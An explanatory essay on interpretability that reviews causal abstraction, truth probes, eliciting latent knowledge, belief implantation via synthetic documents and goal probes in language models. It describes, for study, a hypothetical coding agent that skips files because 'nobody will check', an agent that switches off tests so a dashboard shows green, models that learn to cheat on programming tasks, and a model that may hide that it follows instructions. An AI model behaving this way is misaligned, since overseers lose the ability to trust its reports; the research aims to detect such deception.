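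Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each task. The decrease was significant only up to four tasks. Training on slightly noisy inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

A language model differs greatly from a network that computes XOR, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Méloux and colleagues tested a network somewhat larger than the XOR one, which told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But that result concerns only circuits, and a circuit counts as valid if it gives the right outputs, which is a weak requirement. The multi-task result also gives some reason to expect fewer explanations per task in a model that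 uses the same neurons for thousands of tasks. Those who expect the problem to disappear in large models still have to show that it does.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers may use any alignment map at all, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

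1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

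The theorem covers interchange interventions, which swap in values from runs on actual inputs. The proof relies on the fact that the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation. Since a layer's activations determine the input, the map can recover the input from them, calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs and include it in the new description. After a swap, the map can convert the result back into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires.

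Re-describing a circuit can create a step that the original lacks. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that does the task with two pairs of numbers by working out the answer directly from all four. It also records whether the first pair matches, but never uses this record. If we define a new variable that is 1 when the record and the answer agree, it is 1 exactly when the second pair matches. We can therefore describe the circuit as checking both pairs and comparing the results. To change the result for the first pair without changing the second, we have to change the record and the answer together. The output then changes as the algorithm predicts, but only because we changed the answer directly.

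This is a serious problem for using interventions to attribute beliefs. Networks A and B from the earlier example give the same outputs on every input, although A skips the unread file because of its "already read" signal and B because of its "nobody will check" signal. If they also meet the theorem's other conditions, the mistaken agent's algorithm can be mapped onto B and the deceptive agent's onto A. This resembles the problem with the rock, except that these mappings do support claims about what would happen under interventions.

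Sutter and colleagues then tested whether researchers could find such maps in practice. They trained a small network on a harder version of the matching task, in which each item was a list of four numbers, and tried to align three algorithms with it. With linear maps, which amount to rotations and reflections, the accuracy for two of the algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. Their most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights. Accuracy for the third algorithm, which begins by copying the first item, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

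Their other experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and reached 100% on models with random weights. The theorem does not predict this, because a random network fails condition 5. The random models could not do the task, so the map must have supplied much of the ability the algorithm describes.

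### Linear maps, new cases and simpler explanations

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues argue that later parts of a system can easily use information in linear form, so such information is more likely to affect what the system does. Sutter and colleagues' results also favour linear maps somewhat. As the largest Pythia model learned to choose the right name, the accuracy of its linear maps rose roughly in step with its own, whereas the most complex non-linear maps scored almost perfectly throughout. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

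Linear maps can also miss information that a network represents. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length, and no linear map can separate the two. Geiger and colleagues knew of no comparable case in a large language model, though the evidence for more complex representations is growing. If researchers find no linear trace of a belief, the model may still have the belief in another form.

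A successful linear map can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can combine features that have no causal connection in the model, so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps made this more likely, and one set of them made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Requiring a linear map also doesn't make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to unrotated neurons, which is stricter than allowing any linear map, and still found 159 perfect mappings.

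A more demanding test is whether a mapping works on cases unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but badly on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. A map that captured how the model keeps track of people should work whatever their names are. Geiger and colleagues see this ability to generalise as the main difference between running an algorithm and having behaviour that the algorithm explains. They accept that a network runs every algorithm some map can fit to it, but they think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

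Some evidence suggests that mechanisms help with such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as a question that gave a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Features without this kind of causal support may be less dependable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites cases where features from sparse autoencoders, a popular method, failed to carry over to different data. For a coding agent, investigators could locate an "already read" signal on short jobs and then check whether it still predicts which files the agent opens on long ones. An explanation that relied on a contrived map would probably fail this test. But two explanations could both pass if the tests never include the conditions under which their predictions differ.

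Preferring simpler maps requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide this. Researchers who train probes have argued for years about the same trade-off, since a powerful probe can memorise answers that the network never uses. Someone could instead appeal to natural properties, as Lewis did, but would then need to say which properties of activations are natural.

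*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running every interpretability method on randomised versions of the network as well as the trained one, a check that does not require a theory of simplicity. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for chance. Similarly, if a map scores 100% on both a trained model and one with random weights, the score is not evidence of what the model learned. This check would have exposed the alignments with Pythia, but it cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network and both fail on the random one. According to the paper, simplicity often cannot distinguish between them either, since two explanations may be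 mirror images and equally short.

### Living with several explanations

Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, named after Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues suggest that different explanations of a network may be like these formulations, in which case people who only want to predict and control the network could use any explanation that works.

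*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this attitude more precise. Researchers should first state which kinds of explanation they will consider and which questions an explanation has to answer, such as what the network would do if a certain activation were 0. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest average error over those questions, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. If several candidates tie, the researchers should report them all. When at least one candidate answers every question correctly, dropping questions never reduces the number of ties, so researchers who want a more definite result should ask more questions or consider fewer kinds of explanation.

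How many explanations fit may also depend on when two explanations count as different. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this definition to test whether two models work in the same way, without having to describe how either works. They change parts of one model that don't matter for the task, producing a variant that should work like the original. They then check whether the original's activations are more like the variant's or the other model's. The score is 1 if each is closer equally often, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

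Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Networks with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the counting networks. On sentences about who gave something to whom, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. A few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva are not sure why.

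The test measures how well a linear function converts one set of activations into the other, so the dispute about linearity applies to it too. It also does not determine what the shared computation is about. Two coding agents might score 1 because both rely on "already read" or because both rely on "nobody will check".

### Differences that change an attribution

Many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted would not imply different beliefs or goals. They treat two explanations as incompatible if both place the same algorithm in different parts of a network. In a second XOR network, for example, either of two neurons could compute the step "at least one input is 1". If a coding agent stored "already read" in two places, it would have the same belief whichever one an investigator found. The duplication would still matter for repairs, since the agent might keep skipping files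 after someone switched off one copy.

Other differences are matters of labelling. Two of the formulas that fit the second network, "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is false that both are 1 or neither is", used the same neurons. One neuron stood for "at least one" in the first formula and for its negation, "neither", in the second.

Some interpretations of that network differed only about situations that no input can produce. One neuron in the first layer was on unless both inputs were 1, and another was on only when both were 0, so the second was never on without the first. Méloux and colleagues could therefore read a later neuron as either "the first is on" or "at least one of them is on". An intervention could turn on the second without the first, but both readings would still predict the same output, because in both the output ignored the later neuron.

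An attribution does change when the steps of two algorithms have different truth conditions and lead to different actions in some situations, as "already read" and "nobody will check" do. If maps are restricted to the two signals themselves, interventions show that network A relies on one and network B on the other. The theorem removes this result only by allowing maps that treat a change to one signal as a change to the other. None of the experiments described here found two explanations of a trained language model that used simple maps, held up on new cases and attributed conflicting beliefs to it, but nobody has searched a large model thoroughly enough to rule out such a pair.

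Interchange interventions are least helpful in deciding whether a system has made a mistake, because they run into Fodor's disjunction problem again. Network A treats an unread generated file as already read because of its header. An algorithm whose variable is "already read or has such a header" gets a higher accuracy than one whose variable is just "already read", but under the first algorithm the agent has no false belief. If we always chose the explanation with the highest accuracy, we would tend to reclassify errors as correct beliefs.

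Geiger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty and suggest that a slightly less accurate algorithm may be the better explanation if it is simpler, predicts more in new situations, or describes a standard the system corrects itself towards. If the agent opens the file when someone points out that it hasn't, and later stops treating such headers as a sign that it has read a file, "already read" better describes what the signal was for.

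## Testing for beliefs inside language models

A signal for "already read" would be a belief about one kind of fact. Many researchers have looked for a more general internal state that marks any statement the model takes to be true. If a model has such a state, reading it would show what the model believes about files, cities or its own situation, regardless of what it writes.

### Four conditions for a belief

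*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that a model's internal state should meet to count as belief-like. Each condition is a matter of degree, and a state can meet one and fail another.

| Condition | What it requires | A state that meets it but fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state mostly matches the truth on questions the model should be able to answer | It marks "Paris is in France" as true, and "Paris is not in France" as true as well |
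| Coherence | The state respects logic and does not change when someone rewords a sentence | It handles "not" and "and" correctly for sentences about cities, but the model uses a different state for sums |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works on every subject | It marks truths on every subject, but nothing later in the model depends on it |
| Use | The model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to work out its output | – |

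Requiring accuracy serves much the same purpose as the principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein reason that a model's actual beliefs should help to explain its success, so an internal state that is usually wrong about obvious facts is a poor candidate for belief. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state should not represent both "even" and "odd" as true.

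Testing whether a model uses an internal representation requires changing that representation. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" in the direction that represents falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation. The test is harder when nobody knows the model's goal, because true beliefs are as useful to a model that is trying to deceive as to one that is trying to answer honestly.

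The uniformity condition mainly benefits the investigator. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track the truth using different internal states for different subjects. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no one could read them all from a single state. A model that fails this condition may therefore still have determinate beliefs.

Their case for looking inside models was partly that models' behaviour gave little evidence of what they believed. In 2024, language models mostly produced text, and nobody could pay them for winning bets, as economists do to get people to reveal their beliefs. Coding agents now make long series of choices, so behaviour is better evidence than it was.

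### The search for a truth direction

Collin Burns and colleagues published an early method in 2022 that relied on coherence alone. They added "True" to one copy of a statement and "False" to another, then searched for a direction in the activations on which the two copies got opposite verdicts, without using labels for which statements were true (*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, 2026).

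Let *p*⁺ be the probe's output for the copy marked "True" and *p*⁻ its output for the copy marked "False", both between 0 and 1. The search minimises

(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises outputs that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so a probe that reversed every verdict would get the same penalty.

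Many other probes would do just as well. A probe could use any division of statements into two groups, such as long and short. If it outputs 1 and 0 for the two copies of a long statement, and 0 and 1 for the two copies of a short one, its penalty is always zero, even though it doesn't track truth. A linear probe can do this only if the activations combine length and the added word along a single direction. That condition isn't necessary for some other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that arbitrary features can pass the consistency test, and their experiments produced probes that detected some other prominent feature instead of knowledge.

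Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied on accuracy instead. In 2023 they trained a classifier on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, and it did well on their data. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data included "Penguins can fly" but nothing like "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negations to a set of common facts, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained it on other negated sentences.

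Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found more encouraging results later that year. Their probes transferred between topics and sentence structures. Marks and Tegmark could also change whether a model labelled a statement true by altering its activations along the direction they had found. But the direction for ordinary sentences about cities differed from the one for negated sentences.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the difference in 2024 by proposing two directions, a general one for truth and another whose sign reverses when a sentence contains "not". The table shows both signs.

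| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | − | + |

In this example, the last column shows only whether the city is in the country named. Training a probe on just the first two rows cannot separate that property from truth, so the probe may get every negated sentence wrong.

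Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that probes trained on simple sentences got negated sentences backwards in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance of ranking a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means every false statement ranks above every true one. From layer 4, probes trained on simple sentences about cities scored nearly 1 on other sentences of that kind, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored about 0 on negated sentences. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

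The relative importance of the two directions also changed across layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and the general direction dominated after that. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing. The model seems to represent first that Paris and Australia do not belong together, and only later that the sentence denying the link is true, so the early state would be a poor candidate for a belief about the sentence.

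Probes could first detect truth in later layers for sums, and for statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", than for simple facts. Even in later layers, probes did worse as the task required more steps. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the direction that the probes used to identify truth.

Researchers still disagree about whether there is one truth direction or several. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that there are both general and specialised directions. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements whose truth was a matter of definition, fact, logic, fiction or ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is strong evidence of uniformity, but the fiction included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which no well-informed model believes happened. The probes seem to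 track something closer to "correct in its context" than to "true of the world".

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the smaller Llama-3.1-8B uses these directions. They pushed its activations along each one and measured the odds it gave to the right answer to a factual question over a wrong one. Specialised directions raised the odds by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. These effects are small, and the questions covered only factual knowledge, which may have favoured the specialised directions. Still, the general direction closely resembled the state in the first table that marks truths on every subject but doesn't affect what the model does.

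### Othello and the investigator's concepts

The Othello-playing network shows how much a probe's success can depend on researchers' choice of concepts. Kenneth Li and colleagues labelled each tile black or white and used non-linear probes to read the board. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg later found that linear probes were enough when they labelled each tile by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours").

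A linear probe for "black" faces the same kind of reversal that "not" causes. Let *m* be 1 if a tile is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The tile is black exactly when *mt* = 1. If the network stores *m* along one direction, that direction corresponds to "black" on Black's turns and "white" on White's. The probe has to work on every turn, so it fails even though the network tracks every tile.

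Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, so both always describe the same board. But when the turn passes, a black tile stays black while changing from "mine" to "yours". With "mine" and "yours", the same reading of the network works on every turn. This is a reason, beyond the researchers' taste, to think the network represents tiles that way.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, use the case to warn that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. Negative results can also mislead. Someone who had tried only linear probes for "black" and "white" might have concluded that the network had no beliefs about the board.

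### What a truth probe may track instead

Many other properties apply to almost the same statements as "true" in any set that researchers can label with confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community", and Friedman and Duede add "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts".

Researchers can rule out some of these rival interpretations by using better examples. Common misconceptions can separate "true" from "widely believed". Separating "true" from "accepted by scientists" is harder, because researchers would need statements that they know to be true but that scientists reject. No labels can separate "true" from "what the labellers think is true".

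Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, made this problem well known in 2021 through their work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check. They imagined training a reporter, a program that reads a model's internal states and answers questions about them. The reporter might become a direct translator, which reports what the model believes, or a human simulator, which works out and reports what a person looking at the evidence would believe.

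Suppose a reporter answers the question "Did the tests pass?" about a coding agent's work, and human reviewers grade its answers by looking at a dashboard.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The tests passed and the dashboard is green | They passed | They passed |
| The tests failed and the dashboard is red | They failed | They failed |
| The agent switched the tests off and the dashboard is green | They did not run | They passed |

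Training on the first two situations rewards both reporters equally. In the third, reviewers who trust the dashboard would penalise the direct translator. Researchers can stage such cases without telling the reviewers about the tampering, and use their own knowledge to determine the correct answer. This rules out a reporter that simulates the reviewers, but not one that simulates the researchers. That reporter and the direct translator would give different answers only when the model has information the researchers lack, which is when the researchers would most want to use a reporter.

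This is underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. The agent's internal state may contain a definite record that the tests did not run, but it is hard to train something to read that record.

Ying and colleagues came close to testing for the problem. They told a model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a user would expect false statements. They then labelled its true statements as the lies. On these labels, a probe should have scored close to 0 if it tracked truth and close to 1 if it tracked what the user expected. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, so they seem to have tracked neither cleanly.

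Those probes also scored about 0.55 on sycophantic answers. Ying and colleagues asked science questions, then asked them again with a note from a user who claimed expertise, such as a mathematics PhD, and gave an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so some of the switches may have been honest changes of mind. The labels would then count a probe as wrong for correctly classifying those answers as sincere. Probes trained on all the kinds of data together did much better, but this shows only that the activations differ when a model switches, not that the model is lying.

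*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related problem. A probe fitted only to cases where a model does as it is told cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give. The probe can then fail on other cases, even though the truth can still be read from the activations.

Truth probes might also track a statement's coherence or likelihood instead of belief in it, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges. The study applied truth probes to models that were playing people from earlier eras. It also found a separate direction in the activations that distinguished falsehoods people of the era believed from falsehoods they didn't, and this direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. So the activations can represent that a character would endorse a statement without representing the statement as true, which helps somewhat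 in distinguishing a model's own beliefs from those of a character it is playing.

### Implanting a false belief

Some researchers have tried to make up for the shortage of known beliefs by creating them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to subtle technical errors and absurdities, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true.

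The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and kept the most effective. For mechanistic editing, they directly altered the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. For synthetic document finetuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

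To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved the claim without asking about it directly. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F, for example, had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had been trained on a falsehood and should reason from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

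Finally, they applied a truth probe trained on 200 general-knowledge questions and counted how often it classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and looked for any linear probe that could pick out the false ones while still recognising genuine truths.

| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Synthetic documents |
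|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually, except for absurd claims |
| Keeps the claim under challenge | Often gives it up | Poorly | Usually, except for absurd claims |
| Standard probe classifies the claim as true | Usually, except for absurd claims | Poorly | Usually, except for absurd claims |
| Stricter probe can detect that the claim is false | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the most plausible claims |

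The results for prompting cast doubt on standard truth probes. Prompted models used the claim and the probe classified it as true, yet the models often abandoned it when challenged. Either they believed the claim only briefly, or the probe was detecting what was true according to the instructions. The second explanation fits better with the finding that probes transfer to fiction.

The stricter probe did not detect any of the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and it missed three of the five dated shortly before. But even when a probe detects an invented claim, that does not show that the model disbelieved it. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected their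 style.

The absurd claims produced the clearest signs of a mixed state. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. It may be a mistake to ask which of these shows what the model really believed. Describing both dispositions would predict its behaviour better than saying only that it believed the law or that it didn't.

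Labelling every document as false weakened belief only in the absurd claims, but training on conversations in which the model was told to pretend stopped it from coming to believe the claim. Letting a reasoning model think for longer changed its position in at most about 10% of cases.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents meant to implant views on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed models' answers to direct questions, but not their behaviour on other tasks. Those subjects involve values as well as facts, which may explain why the documents did not influence behaviour as others have. Smith and colleagues similarly say that how much a belief varies with context probably depends more on its content than on how the model acquired it.

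*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a test that an implanted belief can fail after passing all the usual ones. Models that learn to cheat on programming tasks often start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling them during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this. Jose and Stastny tried to give a model the same view before that training, using about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model endorsed the view, applied it in related contexts and defended it in debate.

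They then trained the model to cheat, and it became more misaligned than models without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. When they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical stances that the model had not previously connected with it, later training did spread those stances as intended.

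The model may have only learned to talk as if cheating were acceptable, or it may have believed this while an older association between cheating and bad behaviour still controlled what it learned. People's sincere opinions do not always control their habits either, so I would not treat the result as proof that the model lacked the belief. But it does show that two models can look alike on every test of a belief and still differ in how further training changes them. A developer who plans more training needs to know about that difference, whether or not it counts as a difference in belief.

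In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to adopt whatever claim they placed in a special part of its prompt. They then measured how often the model acted on claims that were not in its training data, without mentioning where the claims came from. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The model still abandoned claims more easily under pressure than models trained on documents about a single claim.

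They also rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, which made it do so more often. They acknowledge that this makes the measure less trustworthy, since the model may have learned to hide that it was following instructions. So they counted how often the model's middle layers pointed towards words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were common when the original model read a false claim, and rare in the trained models. This is evidence against secret disbelief, but it does not establish belief, since someone absorbed in a novel may not be thinking "false" either.

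### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot distinguish believing a claim from accepting it. They follow the philosopher Michael Bratman in using "accepting" to mean relying on a claim when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For example, an engineer may accept that a bridge will carry the heaviest possible load every day, and design it accordingly, while believing it never will. A state of acceptance could influence a model's output, appear across many subjects and be fairly coherent, so it could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

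Philosophers distinguish belief, which responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, from acceptance, which varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore recommend changing the evidence and the stakes separately and observing the effect of each.

Changing the stakes can change an agent's behaviour without changing its belief. Suppose an agent gives a credence of 0.95 to the claim that a file has not changed since it last read it, and that rereading the file takes 1 unit of time. If an error would waste 10 units, rereading saves an expected 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so the agent should carry on. If an error would waste 100, rereading saves an expected 5, so it should reread. To show acceptance, an investigator has to find that the agent's confidence changes when only the stakes change.

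A probe could help distinguish belief from acceptance. Researchers could use it to read the same internal state before low-stakes and high-stakes versions of a task with identical evidence. If the probe's reading stayed steady but the model did more rereading when the stakes were high, that would favour belief. If the probe's reading fell as the stakes rose, that would suggest acceptance, provided the researchers had checked that the probe was not just responding to words about danger. Friedman and Duede are right that existing probe data were not built for this, and they say that designing suitable data is a research task. Their objection therefore applies to the experiments done so far, and probe researchers can answer it with better ones.

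In their implanted-fact experiments, Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model kept up the pretence well under direct questions but dropped the claim when told to examine its own reasoning, whereas models trained on documents usually kept it. Pretending is close to acceptance, so these results already partly show the kind of behavioural difference Friedman and Duede want.

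Their distinction also exposes a weakness in the robustness tests. Slocum and colleagues counted a model's holding on to a claim through four turns of convincing argument as evidence of belief. If beliefs respond to evidence, holding on could just as well count against belief. A better test would check whether the model, as a believer should, keeps its claim under mere pressure, such as a user repeating "are you sure?", but revises it when given evidence it can check, such as a thermometer reading.

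Friedman and Duede go further and propose that research on models should start from behaviour. Researchers would vary a model's instructions, tools, prompts and conversation history, and use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They borrow the argument from neuroscience, where biologists had been applying the wrong kind of electrical signal to weakly electric fish, and so discovered how the fish filter their prey's signals only after observing them hunt.

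The fish example supports starting with behaviour, but the discovery also required looking inside the fish. Networks A and B rely on different signals to skip the same files, so they would get the same result on every behavioural test, however severe. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the signals themselves, and they can use behaviour in varied situations to work out which signals are worth changing.

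## Testing for goals and deceptive intent

Researchers can check a belief probe against the facts, but they have no comparable check for goals, because no external fact makes one goal the correct one for an agent to have. The closest substitute is the score used to train the agent, but the agent may not be aiming at that score. If every training task was easy to finish, a probe for "wants to finish" could just as well be detecting "wants to claim to have finished".

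A test for an agent's goals can't be checked against behaviour alone, because an agent that moves away from a target may want something else or may be wrong about where the target is.

### A goal in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate these explanations by measuring beliefs and behaviour together. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid with walls and asked it to reach a marked square one move at a time. The model could see the whole map, so missing information could not explain its mistakes.

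The system chose a best move 97.3% of the time on grids 7 squares wide and 78.7% of the time on grids 15 squares wide. It made no mistakes on grids without walls, but chose a best move only 66.6% of the time on the most maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This pattern suggests that the system is trying to reach the goal and finds some grids harder than others.

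The model also moved towards objects irrelevant to its task. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Judging by its moves alone, the model could have had a minor goal of collecting keys, or it could have wrongly believed it would need one.

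To find out what the model believed about the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to classify each square from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A non-linear probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids 11 squares wide, its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The positions the non-linear probe predicted for the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

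The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best moves on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been mistakes about the layout. But the real grid predicted the moves better than the decoded map in almost every condition. The decoded maps did better once the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, though each extra position can make more moves count as correct.

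Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not use earlier moves to predict later ones. Before the model reasoned, the best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time (0.25⁵), but this is a weak baseline because routes through a grid often continue in the same direction. After the model reasoned, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but the map and the longer plans became harder to decode.

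Arghal and colleagues could not show that the model used the information the probes decoded. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had worked, did not change the model's moves. To change them, the researchers had to replace activations in every layer at once, and at other tokens.

Even a perfect readout of a model's map and planned route would not reveal its goal. A model that wanted to avoid the marked square would also have to represent the square's location. If the user tells a model to go to the square, it will plan the same route whether it wants to reach the square or to do as the user says. Researchers could try to distinguish these two goals by cancelling the instruction halfway and seeing whether the model keeps going.

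### States that resemble intentions

Other researchers have found internal states that seem to direct what a model does. One kind is the function vector. Researchers can extract one from the model's activations on a prompt containing pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small". When they add it to the activations on an unrelated prompt, the model gives opposites. Another kind is a feature that promotes a particular output. When one of Anthropic's models wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible rhyme word were active before it began the second line. Suppressing them made the model end the line with a different word.

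In *Intention-like Representations in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams checks such states against five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. He finds that they resemble human intentions in many respects but differ in important ways. The resemblance seems strongest in the rhyme case, because the state comes before the model writes the rhyme and the model builds a line that leads up to it.

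Both kinds of state concern what to output, and an investigator needs to know more than that. Well before an agent writes "I reviewed all the files", it might have a state that leads it to write that sentence. That would show that the sentence was not accidental, but an honestly mistaken agent could have the same state.

### Stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals in what models say they prefer. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, presented each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to every outcome. They assumed that the utility of an outcome *x* varies randomly around an average *μ*(*x*) with variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

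Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*))),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

No set of utilities fits a model that usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and concluded that coherent value systems emerge in larger models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that a human life was worth more in some countries than in others.

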